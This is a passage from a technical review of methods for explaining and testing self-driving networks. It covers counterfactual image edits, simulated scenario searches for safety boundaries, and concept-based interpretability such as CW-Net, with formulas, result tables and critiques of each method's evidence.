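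Jacob and colleagues also tested STEEX on classifiers with a known basis for their decisions. They trained three networks to judge whether a face was young, one using only the top of each portrait, one only the middle and one only the bottom. The edits mainly changed hats and hair for the first network, the nose and eyes for the second, and the neck and clothing for the third. This is good evidence that the edits reflect what a network uses, although a centred portrait is much easier to edit than a street scene.

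Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, object that a region chosen by a person may not contain the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. They let a Grad-CAM heat map choose instead. During training, their generator pays a penalty for changes outside the highlighted area:

‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − s)‖₁.

Here x is the original image, x′ the edited one, and s the heat map, with values from 0 to 1. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A change carries no penalty where s is 1 and the full penalty where s is 0.

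In one scene, SAFE flipped "stop" to "go" by fading out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turning a street sign into a green traffic light. The image doesn't show which of the three changes were needed. SAFE also inherits Grad-CAM's faults. If the heat map misses the facades, SAFE is unlikely to find that a red gleam can stop the car. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach with a newer type of image editor.

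### Scores for realism, size and success

Researchers usually score these methods on realism, the size of the change, and success rate. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures realism by comparing the statistics of a set of edited images with those of real ones, and a lower score is better. LPIPS measures the size of the change by estimating how different two images look to a person. The success rate is the share of edits that flip the decision.

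OCTET's success rate ranged from about 80 to 100 per cent, depending on λ and the decision. Its images were more realistic than STEEX's, and they were also closer to the originals when Zemni and colleagues allowed OCTET to change only appearance, as STEEX does. STEEX flipped more than 99.5 per cent of decisions for each of five classifiers, four of which classified faces. SAFE flipped 93.8 per cent, compared with about 56 per cent for two general image-translation methods.

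Samadi and colleagues report that SAFE improves on OCTET and STEEX by more than half in both realism and size of change. The comparison is weak because SAFE edited smaller images, which have less detail to get wrong, and explained a different type of classifier. Its images were 128 × 256 pixels, while the figures for OCTET and STEEX come from papers that used images of 512 × 256 pixels.

A high success rate is also limited evidence that a method is useful, because the optimiser is designed to produce flips. A useless method that replaced every photograph with the same picture of a red light could score 100 per cent on flips to "stop". None of the three scores measures whether a person learns anything true about the model.

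### A study with a planted flaw

Zemni and colleagues tested this with the right-turn classifier mentioned earlier, which they had deliberately trained to react to cars on both sides of the road. They randomly split volunteers who knew something about deep learning into two groups of 20.

Both groups first studied 16 road images with the classifier's decision on each. One group also saw an OCTET counterfactual for every image. Everyone then saw 12 new images, without counterfactuals, and predicted what the classifier would decide. In each set, the classifier's answers were split equally among correct "yes", incorrect "yes", correct "no" and incorrect "no", so a participant who just judged correctly whether the car could turn would have matched the classifier only half the time. Zemni and colleagues prepared five versions of the test to reduce the influence of particular images.

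| Group | Participants | Correct predictions | Named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| With counterfactuals | 20 | 70% | 65% |
| Without explanations | 20 | 52.5% | 0% |

The difference in predictions is about two extra correct answers out of 12, and it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0028). After the predictions, participants wrote about how the classifier behaved and whether they had noticed anything unexpected. The last column counts those who used the word "left", which 13 people in the first group did. The group without explanations wrote about yellow lines, cars on the right and the distance to the car in front. One participant with counterfactuals asked whether the developers had mirrored training images without changing the labels, which an engineer could check in the training code.

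This study is the best evidence that counterfactual edits help people find a fault in a driving model, but its comparison group had no explanations, so it doesn't show that edits work better than heat maps. The flaw also suited OCTET because it depended on the position of cars, which OCTET can move. A classifier that relied on wet tarmac might have been harder to catch. Seven of the 20 people who saw the counterfactuals still missed the flaw.

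### Editing with diffusion models

OCTET and STEEX rebuild the whole photograph before they edit it, which loses some detail. Most newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. To make a counterfactual, they add some noise to the original photograph, then remove it in steps. At each step, the gradient of the decision model pushes the image towards the target decision.

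DiME, the first method of this kind, was slow. The decision model needs a clean image as input, so DiME ran a second round of noise removal inside every step, which *FiRe* (2026) identifies as the main reason for the slowness. In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) replace this second round with a one-step estimate of the clean image, which makes their method over 30 times faster. They also confine the edit to the tenth of the image where the decision model's gradient is strongest, reselecting that tenth at each step. Their results for a classifier that chooses between "forward" and "slow down" on BDD100K images are as follows.

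| Method | FID (lower is more realistic) | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| STEEX | 58.8 | 99.5% |
| TiME | 51.5 | 81.8% |
| DiME | 7.94 | 90.5% |
| MaskDiME | 3.19 | 100% |
| ACE | 1.02 | 99.9% |

The drop in FID from 58.8 to about 3 overstates the progress. An editor that changes only a tenth of a photograph scores well largely because the rest is still the original, a bias Guo and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that no dataset contains the correct counterfactual for an image, so nobody can check directly whether an edit shows the true cause of a decision.

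The scores also vary between papers. Guo and colleagues report that DiME flipped 91.7 per cent of decisions on BDD-OIA, a set of 20,000 driving scenes with labels for permitted actions, but Qiao and colleagues report only 60.5 per cent. Differences in settings or test images may explain the gap, so an engineer should not choose a tool by comparing numbers across papers.

Qiao and colleagues try to stop the editor from changing "spurious" features, which correlate with the correct label but don't cause it. They argue that changing the shape of a traffic sign is less informative than changing what is on it. They train a separate network to recognise spurious features and penalise any edit that alters them. The method did about as well as ACE on driving scenes.

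This aim is questionable for a safety engineer. If a network brakes because of red gleams on buildings, it is using a spurious cue, and the engineer needs to see that cue. Qiao and colleagues found that the success rate fell as they raised the penalty, and they conclude that shortcuts had produced many of the earlier flips. Their method may therefore produce cleaner images while hiding the most important faults. Comparing the edits with and without the penalty would be more useful, because any flip that disappears when the penalty is added may have relied on a shortcut.

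### Planners and reinforcement learning

A planner that outputs a trajectory has no class label for the optimiser to target, so the engineer has to rewrite L_decision. To search for an edit that makes the planner stop, for example, the engineer could make L_decision penalise any planned trajectory whose speed never falls below 0.5 metres per second.

A simpler approach is to choose the edit in advance and see how the planner responds. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, with an end-to-end model that uses one front camera, the car's recent motion and its intended route. They changed only the image, using an editor that follows written instructions. Turning a green traffic light red changed the planned trajectory from driving on to a full stop, and adding a stop sign made the trajectory shorter. They made the edits mainly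 to test features inside the network, and did not look for the smallest change that would flip the plan. The experiment shows that the planner responds to red lights, but not how close it was to stopping before the edit.

Other work explains policies trained by reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) studied simulated cars on a motorway and at a roundabout. The policies received four successive overhead images of the traffic. The researchers tried two existing image generators, but one did not work at the roundabout and the other placed vehicles off the road.

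They therefore trained a small surrogate model to imitate each policy from a list of vehicle positions and speeds. The optimiser changes numbers in the list until the surrogate picks another action. The simulator then draws the new scene, and the edit counts only if the original policy makes the same switch. To change one policy's action from "faster" to "left", the search moved the vehicle in front closer. Between 87 and 97 per cent of edits passed the check on the motorway, but only 61 to 87 per cent at the roundabout. Without the check, up to two in five explanations at the roundabout would have described the surrogate rather than the policy.

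Some explanations of a policy's decisions don't involve the scene. Gajcin and Dusparic (*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) argue that the definition of a counterfactual explanation used for classifiers doesn't carry over directly, because a policy takes sequences of actions and pursues goals. If a car moves right because its exit is coming up, an optimiser might find that shifting a nearby lorry would have kept the car in its lane, and the engineer wouldn't learn that the exit was the reason.

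Several recent methods therefore change something other than the image:

- *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for different actions that would have led to a better outcome.
- *BXRL* (2026) looks for the smallest change to the policy that would alter a behaviour. In its driving example, reducing collisions means choosing "slower" more often and "faster" less often when a vehicle is close ahead.
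- *CounterScene* (2026) changes one road user's behaviour in simulation until a safe scene becomes dangerous.
- *D'BEAST* (2026) repeats a simulated car's training with a bad experience left out.

These methods are still far from being used on roads. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), counterfactuals for reinforcement learning have so far appeared only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. The motorway simulator, where a policy chooses among five actions, is only slightly less simple.

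### Where edits mislead

The generator may change more than the engineer notices. Zemni and colleagues found that most unwanted changes in OCTET come from the reconstruction, before the search for a different decision begins. In nearly 9 per cent of images, the reconstruction alone altered a decision. STEEX reconstructions sometimes lose lane markings or brake lights, so a decision may change because a brake light disappeared, while the engineer notices only that a car changed colour.

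Two checks catch many of these errors. The engineer can run the decision model on the unedited reconstruction and discard the case if the decision has already changed. If an edit then changes the decision, the engineer can undo the visible changes one at a time and in combination. The three changes in the SAFE example have only eight combinations, which a computer can test in seconds.

Many different edits can flip the same decision. In the toy planner's braking scene, either switching off the brake lights or removing the lead car makes the planner stop braking, so a report that shows only one of these edits is incomplete. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) gives a similar example in which a face classifier stops labelling a person as blond after an edit that darkens the hair or adds a beard. It argues that minimising distance from the original is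 not enough to produce reliable and distinct explanations.

Counterfactuals handle one case better than Shapley values. For the planner that brakes for either a pedestrian or a red light, the smallest edit that changes the decision removes both.

Repeating the search doesn't reliably uncover the alternatives. In a test on faces, Guo and colleagues ran several methods five times each with different random noise. ACE produced nearly the same image every time. DiME's images varied much more, but often in irrelevant parts of the background. Targeting a different object in each search is a better way to find separate causes.

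Which edit counts as smallest also depends on the generator. OCTET measures an edit's size by adding changes in position to changes in style, but there is no natural way to weigh moving a car two metres against brightening its lights. A generator with different units could rank the same two edits in the opposite order.

An edit may also show something that is impossible on a road, such as brake lights with no car attached. It may turn a traffic light green while the crossing traffic still behaves as if it had right of way. Such an edit is evidence about the network, but it is not yet a triggering condition under ISO 21448, because a triggering condition must be able to occur in a real scenario. A red gleam on a facade could come from a neon sign or a low sun, so an engineer could look for similar scenes in the fleet's logs or stage one on a test track.

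The opposite problem is that a generator can't add what it has not learned to draw, and this is harder to notice. If its training images contain few roadworks, it may never add an arrow board to a closed lane, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that arrow boards don't affect the driving system's decision.

Finally, most of the evidence comes from small classifiers. The networks that OCTET and STEEX explain on driving scenes take one still image and output yes-or-no labels, such as whether the car could move forward and whether it could stop. Both labels can be "yes" at once, so a flip in one does not necessarily mean the car would brake. One participant in the user study complained that "turn right" seemed to mean changing lanes.

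A deployed planner may combine several cameras with lidar and a memory of earlier frames, but none of the image editors described here makes matching changes across all of these inputs.

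## Searching simulated scenarios for the line between safe and unsafe

A simulator can make matching changes across cameras, lidar and memory, because it computes every sensor reading from one model of the scene. If an engineer starts a pedestrian two metres closer to the car, she appears closer in every camera image and lidar scan, and in the earlier frames that the planner keeps in memory. The simulation also runs in closed loop, so the engineer sees whether the car hits her as well as whether it brakes. Searching this way can be slow, because a single run can take minutes and a search may need thousands of runs.

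### Scenarios as lists of numbers

A search has to change scenarios in small steps, so engineers write each scenario as a vector of numbers, φ. For a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, φ might hold the car's speed, the distance at which she appears, her walking speed, the fog's density and the road's grip. Once every entry has a value, the simulator can run the scenario.

The vector can also describe the road. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested systems that steer a car along a lane. They built each road from five segments, each with an angle and a length, so ten numbers define a road. The simulator records how far the centre of the car strays from the centre of the lane, and the test fails if that distance ever exceeds 2.2 metres.

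A score that measures how close a run came to failing guides a search better than a pass or fail result alone. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) gives every run a score F(φ), which is zero or more for a pass and negative for a failure. In the pedestrian scenario, F could be the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian, minus the gap that the safety requirement sets. If the requirement is one metre, runs with gaps of 1.1 metres and six metres both pass, but their scores of 0.1 and 5 show that the first was much closer to failing.

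### The decision and the outcome

The decision boundary in the planner and the boundary between safe and unsafe outcomes, F(φ) = 0, can lie far apart. Suppose a car at 50 km/h comes round a bend and detects a stalled lorry d metres ahead. Its planner brakes gently if d is more than 35 metres and hard if it is less. Hard braking begins after half a second and slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, so the car needs

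13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 20.7 metres

to stop. The decision flips at 35 metres, while the outcome changes at 20.7.

The car brakes gently when the lorry is at 36 metres and hard when it is at 34 metres, and it stops in time in both cases. The planner makes the same decision at 21 and 20 metres, but the run at 20 metres ends in a collision. Braking hard was the right choice there, so applying an attribution or a scene edit to the planner would reveal no fault. The fault was the speed at which the car had entered the bend earlier. An engineer therefore has to specify whether a search is for changes in the planner's decision or for the line between stopping in time and crashing, since either search may miss the scenes the other would find.

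### Halving the interval

If only one parameter varies, bisection finds the boundary quickly. The engineer starts with one passing and one failing scenario, runs the scenario halfway between them, and keeps the half where one end passes and the other fails. After k halvings, an interval of length L has shrunk to L/2ᵏ.

Suppose the car stops safely for a lorry 50 metres away but hits one 10 metres away. A run at 30 metres passes, so the boundary lies between 10 and 30 metres. A run at 20 fails and one at 25 passes, which narrows the interval to between 20 and 25. After eight runs, the interval has shrunk from 40 metres to about 0.16 metres, between 20.63 and 20.78.

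This precision depends on two assumptions. The first is that the outcome is monotonic, meaning it changes from fail to pass and never changes back. But the planner might hesitate between braking and swerving when the lorry is 26 to 29 metres away, and hit it. None of the eight runs falls in that range, so the engineer would report a boundary at 20.7 metres and miss a second group of crashes at a distance that looks safe.

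Second, the same scenario has to give the same result every time. Sorokin and colleagues point out that simulators often don't do this, for instance because of the timing of messages between the simulator and the driving software. One wrong result makes bisection discard the half that contains the boundary, and no later run can recover it. Repeating each run helps, but a scenario in which the car crashes one time in ten still passes five runs in a row 59 per cent of the time. When outcomes are random, the engineer has to define the boundary by a failure rate, such as one crash in a hundred runs, and estimating a rate that low takes hundreds of runs at each point.

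### Breeding worse scenarios

With several parameters, the boundary is a surface, and bisection along one line finds only a single point on it. Testing every combination of ten values for each of six parameters takes a million runs, or 347 days at 30 seconds per run.

Evolutionary search concentrates simulation runs where failures seem likely. Sorokin and colleagues start with 20 random roads and score each by how far the car strays from its lane. The roads where it strays furthest become parents. Crossover joins the first segments of one parent to the last segments of another, and mutation slightly changes a segment's angle or length. The simulator scores the new roads, the search keeps the old and new roads where the car strays furthest, and the cycle repeats for up to six hours.

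Unless it also rewards variety, such a search fills up with near-copies of the first failure it finds. Sorokin and colleagues therefore also reward roads that differ from those already in an archive, and replace some of the poorer candidates with random roads in every cycle. Even so, an evolutionary search proves nothing about roads it has not tested. It can find a hundred crashes on tight left-hand bends without ever testing a long right-hand bend.

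### Predicting results to save runs

A surrogate model, here a small statistical model that predicts the score F(φ) from the parameters, can replace many of the simulator runs. Jodat and colleagues train one on four fifths of the runs completed so far and estimate its average error e on the remaining fifth. They then generate random scenarios and, for each predicted score F, check the range from F − e to F + e. If the predicted score is 8 and e is 2, the range runs from 6 to 10, so they record a pass without running the simulator. If the predicted score is −1, the range runs from −3 to 1 and includes both failing and passing scores, so they run the scenario and retrain the surrogate with the result. Most simulator runs are therefore near the estimated boundary. Because e is an average, some predictions miss by more, and a few scenarios get the wrong label.

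They compared this method with two that choose every new test near the estimated boundary. One fits a regression tree, a chain of questions such as "is the speed above 14?" that ends in a predicted score, and tests values within 5 per cent of the thresholds that separate passing from failing branches. The other fits a straight boundary with logistic regression. The study covered 16 requirements, 15 for aircraft-control models and one for a network router. None were for cars. Failure rules learned from the surrogate's data classified new random tests correctly 83 per cent of the time on average. When those rules predicted a failure, they were right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 and 62 per cent for the two boundary samplers and 57 per cent for random testing. A large set of results, some of them predicted, was therefore more useful than a small set of real results near the boundary.

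Another way to save time is to make each run faster. *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) ran driving scenarios both at full quality and with faster settings, and learned which of 16 settings could be lowered without changing the verdict, along with which parameter values tend to cause failures. The system under test followed a fixed path and braked when its camera and lidar indicated a coming collision. After training, 74 per cent of runs found a failure, compared with 17 per cent for random scenarios at full quality, and each run took a quarter of the time, so the method found almost 18 times as many failures per hour. A slightly tighter or looser time limit per run reduced that figure to between eight and nine times.

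All three sets of low-compute settings switched off shadows in the camera image. This did no harm when testing this braking system, but a search with these settings could never reveal that a network brakes for shadows.

### Turning results into rules

To explain the results of five thousand runs, analysts fit a model that people can read. A decision tree splits the runs on one condition at a time, using the condition that best separates passes from failures, so each path through the tree reads as a rule. A rule learner such as RIPPER, which Jodat and colleagues use, builds the rules directly. For the stalled lorry, it might produce the rule "if the speed is above 48 km/h and the distance is below 21 metres, then fail". In Jodat and colleagues' experiments, trees needed 40 per cent more rules than RIPPER to describe the failures.

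Many failure rules do not help engineers judge the system's quality. Under one rule for an aircraft's autopilot, the plane fails to reach its target altitude if the nose points steeply down and the throttle stays almost closed for the first 300 seconds. No autopilot could climb under those conditions, and pilots following the aircraft's handbook would avoid them. Jodat and colleagues call such failures spurious. They kept only the rules that held without exception in their data, checked them against the handbook, and confirmed that 47 of the 56 autopilot rules described spurious failures. The other nine could describe real faults, so an engineer would want to read them first.

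If a pedestrian appears three metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, no planner can stop in time, and a search that looks only for collisions will find this scenario repeatedly. Excluding such cases takes judgement, because the planner could sometimes have avoided the collision by slowing down earlier. If the pedestrian came from behind a parked van, for example, a careful driver would have slowed down before reaching it.

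The parameters in a rule also need choosing. Neelofar and Aleti (2022), in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, started with 61 features from one set of driving tests, such as the speed of the nearest obstacle, the traffic light and the fog, and 15 road features from a set of lane-keeping tests. They labelled a run unsafe if the car left the centre of its lane, collided or nearly collided. Their method selects the features that best separate safe from unsafe runs and uses them to place every scenario on a two-dimensional map, with the safe scenarios towards one end. An outline around all feasible combinations of features then shows which areas of the map are untested. Classifiers trained on the selected features predicted test outcomes significantly better than classifiers trained on randomly chosen features, but random choice is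 a weak baseline. The broad definition of "unsafe" is also a weakness, because a feature that explains why a car drifts out of its lane may have little to do with why it hits a cyclist.

### Rules for learned policies

Reinforcement learning is harder to describe in this way, because a failure may build up over many actions. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) evolve whole episodes, where an episode is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Crossover joins the start of one episode to the end of another at similar states, meaning states in which the policy expects nearly the same future reward from every available action. A random forest, a surrogate made of many decision trees, estimates which joined episodes are likely to contain a fault, and the simulator checks the best candidates at the end.

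The search method found more faults than random testing in two standard exercises. In the first, a policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and a fault means the cart leaves its track. With a budget of 5,441 episodes, the search found 2,367 faulty ones on average, compared with 1,789 for random testing. In the second, a car with a weak engine has to climb out of a valley, and the search found 466 faults, compared with 390 for random testing.

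Decision trees then produced rules based on whether an episode contained particular groups of similar states. According to one rule, the cart leaves the track if it nears the right-hand edge with the pole leaning far to the right, and the pole was never nearly upright with room to spare earlier in the episode. This makes sense because the only way to catch the pole is to drive off the edge. The pole-balancing rules had a median precision of 98.75 per cent, so almost every episode they marked as faulty was faulty, and they caught 98.9 per cent of the faults.

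These scores would not hold on real roads. Half of the evaluation episodes were faulty, and even among random episodes about a third were. If only one episode in a thousand were faulty and the rules made errors at the same rates, about 13 of every 14 alarms would be false. The comparison is also flawed because the faulty episodes came from the evolutionary search and the faultless ones from random runs, so the trees may partly have learned to tell spliced episodes from ordinary ones.

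### Changes that should make no difference

Most searches look for crashes, but *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) looks for needless changes in the car's decisions. It starts with a scene in which the car takes the best path, adds objects that leave this path clear, and checks whether the car still takes it. For example, two traffic cones on the lane markings leave enough room to drive between them, so the car has no good reason to switch to a much longer path.

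The search adds, removes or replaces cones and vehicles. To add a vehicle, it calculates where the vehicle could go in the next two seconds and excludes the area that the car and the other road users occupied during that time in the earlier run. It then moves the new vehicle to a point in the remaining area and repeats the calculation. When Cheng and colleagues replayed the original path in the altered scenes, the car could still complete it in 97.9 per cent of them.

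If the car crashes or fails to arrive, Decictor ignores the run. Otherwise it divides the map into squares two metres wide and compares the set of squares C on the original path with the set C′ on the new one:

similarity = |C ∩ C′| / |C ∪ C′|.

Decictor treats two paths as different decisions if their similarity is 0.6 or less. If each path covers 50 squares and they share 40, the similarity is 40/60 = 0.67, so the decision is unchanged. If they share only 35, the similarity is 35/65 = 0.54, so the decision has changed. Among scenes where the decision is unchanged, the search favours those where the path, speed or heading has begun to drift from the original.

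Cheng and colleagues tested Baidu Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving stack, and gave it perfect information about its surroundings, so perception errors could not affect the results. They used six starting scenes, including turns, a U-turn and a junction, and ran each method for four hours per scene. The table gives totals over the six scenes, averaged over ten repetitions. The last column counts only the flips that all the paper's authors judged worse than the original path.

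| Method | Flips found | Clearly worse path |
|---|---|---|
| Decictor | 63.9 | 38.7 |
| Random changes that leave the path clear | 35.4 | 20.9 |
| Best of seven crash-finding tools | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| Unrestricted random changes | 16.7 | 9.5 |

Much of Decictor's gain comes from its rule for where to place objects, since random placement under the same rule found twice as many flips as any crash-finding tool. The paper's check removed about four in ten of Decictor's flips.

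Some of the remaining flips may be sensible caution. The vehicles that Decictor adds are set to stay out of the way, but the planner has to allow for the chance that one pulls out. Flips caused by cones are better evidence of a fault, because cones don't move. Decictor searches for large differences in the path, not small changes to the scene, so a reported scene may contain cones that did not contribute to the flip. An engineer can remove these in the same way as superfluous changes in an edited image.

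### Removing another driver's caution

*CounterScene* searches for the other boundary, where a safe outcome becomes dangerous. It starts with a recorded scene in which nothing went wrong and assumes that somebody's behaviour kept it safe. For example, a driver on a side road may have waited for the car to pass.

The first step is to identify that road user. If two paths cross, each candidate gets the score

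s = v / (Δt + 0.5),

where v is the relative speed in metres per second and Δt the difference in seconds between the two arrivals at the crossing point. A van with a relative speed of 10 that arrives 1.5 seconds after the car scores 5, while a motorcycle with a relative speed of 12 that arrives 3.5 seconds after it scores 3, so the method picks the van. For vehicles in the same lane, the score is the closing speed divided by the smallest gap.

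The second step rewrites the van's path with a diffusion model that generates the movements of all the traffic. Each time the model removes some noise, CounterScene steers the van towards the crossing point, reduces the difference in arrival times towards zero, and penalises jerky movement. It doesn't steer the other road users, but the model lets them react to the van.

CounterScene was tested on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and 22.7 per cent of its altered scenes led to a collision in simulations lasting eight to ten seconds. The rate was 15.3 per cent for STRIVE, an older method that optimises trajectories, and 12.3 per cent for CCDiff, which also uses diffusion. CounterScene's traffic also stayed closer to the recordings than either method's. On scenes from a second collection, nuPlan, CounterScene matched but did not exceed CCDiff's collision rate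 of 40.2 per cent after seven seconds, though its traffic again moved more realistically.

The choice of road user affected realism more than the collision rate. With everything else equal, CounterScene's choice produced collisions in 11 per cent of scenes and a random choice in 10 per cent, but the random choice moved the traffic about 40 per cent further from the recording. Timing had a larger effect on collisions. Removing the step that shrinks the difference in arrival times lowered the collision rate from 11 to 7.5 per cent.

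All of these rates measure how well a method creates danger. They don't measure a planner's safety, partly because each method made 16 attempts per scene and kept the most dangerous one. Some of the collisions may also be spurious, since no planner can avoid every van that drives straight at it. The method also doesn't stop at the boundary, but keeps pushing the van towards the car until the two should collide. An engineer could then use bisection to find the boundary. If the van waited three seconds in the recording and half a second in the altered scene, the engineer could put the planner under test in the car and repeatedly halve the interval between the two waiting times to find the shortest wait that the planner can still handle.

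### Failures that appear in only one simulator

All of these boundaries were found in simulators, and different simulators can give different results for the same scenario. Sorokin and colleagues tested one lane-keeping network in three simulators on the same 70-metre road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

They then built MultiSim, an evolutionary search that runs every road in two simulators at once and favours roads on which the car does badly in both. They tested three lane-keeping networks of different designs and reran some of the failures five times in a simulator that the search had not used. A failure counted as valid only if the car left its lane every time. On average, 70 per cent of the failures MultiSim found were valid. An older method, which searches in each simulator separately and then combines the results, reached 65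 per cent. Searches in a single simulator reached 47 per cent, though their failures had to recur in both of the other simulators.

The results behind these averages varied widely between networks. BeamNG and Donkey together produced 98 to 99 per cent valid failures for two of the networks but only about 26 per cent for the third. The best pair for that network was BeamNG and Udacity, at 80 per cent. An engineer can't know in advance which pair to trust. The strict rule also discards some real problems. A car that leaves its lane in four runs out of five on average has only a 33 per cent chance of doing so five times in a row.

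Some disagreements between simulators have physical explanations. The car in Udacity steers less sharply than the cars in the other two simulators. In BeamNG, one network sometimes cut into the left lane on segments shorter than 15 metres that led into a left-hand bend, but it kept to its lane elsewhere. Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict disagreements. On a map of roads by curvature and number of bends, the predicted disagreements lay between the passing and the failing roads, which is where a boundary search makes most of its runs. An engineer who has narrowed a boundary to 0.16 metres in one simulator should therefore repeat the search in another and report the difference between the two results as the uncertainty.

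Agreement between simulators is still weaker evidence than a test on a track. All three showed an asphalt road through green grass in sunny weather, so a network that fails in rain would have passed in all of them.

### Parameters that matter only together

Some failures depend on a combination of parameters. Suppose a car and a pedestrian each reach a crossing after two, three or four seconds, and neither reacts to the other. The car's arrival time depends on its speed, and the pedestrian's depends on when she sets off.

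| | Pedestrian after 2 s | After 3 s | After 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car after 2 s | Collision | Safe | Safe |
| Car after 3 s | Safe | Collision | Safe |
| Car after 4 s | Safe | Safe | Collision |

Every speed leads to a collision in one case out of three, and so does every starting time. A method that learns about each parameter separately would therefore detect no effect from either. SAVME treats the parameters as independent in this way, which Schlichting and colleagues acknowledge may be an oversimplification.

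A decision tree can describe the table, but it needs a separate rule for each collision. Adding the difference between the two arrival times as a feature reduces these to one rule. Jodat and colleagues found the same with the network router, where they tried 248 ways of grouping the traffic. The most informative rule required the sum of three high-priority classes to stay below 75 per cent of their combined maximum. An expert with more than 25 years of experience said he could not have written that rule from his own knowledge and tests. The search can't create such features, so somebody has to suspect that a sum or a difference matters.

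### Rules that fit the sample

Evolutionary search can make an irrelevant condition look like a cause of failure. If the first serious failure occurs in rain, its descendants inherit the rain along with whatever caused the crash. A decision tree fitted to the results will then give "rain and a short gap" as the rule for failure, even if the rain made no difference. The engineer can check by running new scenarios that satisfy the rule, then rerunning them with only the rain changed.

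The thresholds in a rule also depend on which scenarios the search ran. If the closest lorry for which the car stopped was at 24 metres and the furthest one it hit was at 18, a decision tree will typically put the limit halfway, at 21, although any value in between fits the data. Bisection along that parameter gives a better estimate. The share of failing runs is even less informative, because the search was designed to find failures. Estimating risk from these counts requires knowing how often each scenario occurs on the road.

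Finally, a rule can use only the features that someone included in the vector. Neelofar and Aleti's features record the time of day as morning, noon or night. If a network overlooks white lorries when the sun is low, a rule built from those features could at best link the failures to morning, and an engineer who followed it would still trust the car at sunset.

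## Reading concepts and features inside the network

A scenario search can vary only the features that somebody has listed, but the network may depend on others. A planner converts sensor data into a planned trajectory by computing intermediate numbers called activations, which carry the information about the scene that its later layers use. If an engineer can tell which activations represent a cyclist, she can check whether they were active when the car braked, and change them to see whether the planner would still have braked.

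Activations are hard to interpret because a single one rarely represents a single thing. One activation may rise for brake lights, red shop signs and left-hand bends, while the information about one cyclist is spread over hundreds of activations. To deal with this, researchers either choose a list of concepts beforehand and train a classifier to recognise them in the activations, or use an algorithm to find recurring patterns and then work out what the patterns mean.

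### A planner rebuilt around named concepts

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, uses concepts chosen beforehand, such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described it, and *Nature* published a later version in September 2026.

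CW-Net starts from a trained planner that scores candidate trajectories and picks the best. Kenny and colleagues replace the planner's last layer, which turns activations into scores, with a classifier and a new scoring layer. The classifier estimates how strongly each concept applies, and the scoring layer ranks the trajectories from those estimates.

A simplified version shows the principle. Let hᵢ be the activations for candidate trajectory i, just before the old last layer. The new parts compute

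cᵢ = σ(W hᵢ + b)

ŝᵢ = Σₖ vₖ cᵢₖ.

The function σ maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, so cᵢₖ is the estimated strength of concept k if the car follows trajectory i. The weight vₖ sets how much that concept raises or lowers the score. A real scoring layer can be more complicated than a weighted sum, but its input must be the concept values c, not the activations h.

Training has two aims, which the simplified version can combine in one expression:

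L = L_concept + λ · L_imitate.

The first term penalises wrong concept values. It can use the same logarithmic penalty as the search for scene edits: −log c when the concept is present and −log(1 − c) when it is absent. The second term penalises choices that differ from the original planner's, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The training data contained 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026).

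Suppose a planner has three concepts and two candidate trajectories, "keep going" and "brake". All the numbers here are invented.

| Concept | Weight | Value if the car keeps going | Value if it brakes | Contribution to choosing "brake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to cyclist | −1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | +0.50 |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Travelling at speed | +0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.36 |

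"Keep going" scores −0.24 and "brake" scores −0.10, so the car brakes with a margin of 0.14. The last column adds up to that margin and shows that the cyclist was the only reason to brake. It also gives the distance to the decision boundary in terms of the cyclist concept. If the cyclist value for "keep going" fell from 0.7 to 0.56, the two trajectories would tie.

An engineer who looked only at which concepts were active could easily misread this decision, because the concept with the highest value in the table, "travelling at speed", counts against braking. A dashboard of concept values therefore also needs to show the weights, or some other measure of how each concept affected the choice.

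### Three stops on a test track

Motional tested CW-Net in one of its robotaxis on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. These gaps made it suitable for the test, because some of its stops were hard to explain from the driver's seat.

In one test, the car stopped where there were both parked cars and a pick-up zone. The concept values suggested that it stopped because of the parked cars, not the zone. An engineer can check this explanation by testing whether the car also stops for similar parked cars elsewhere and drives past the zone when it is empty.

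In another case, the car repeatedly braked near a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net had a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", though no stopped vehicle was ahead. Tomov attributes the error to the planner's training data.

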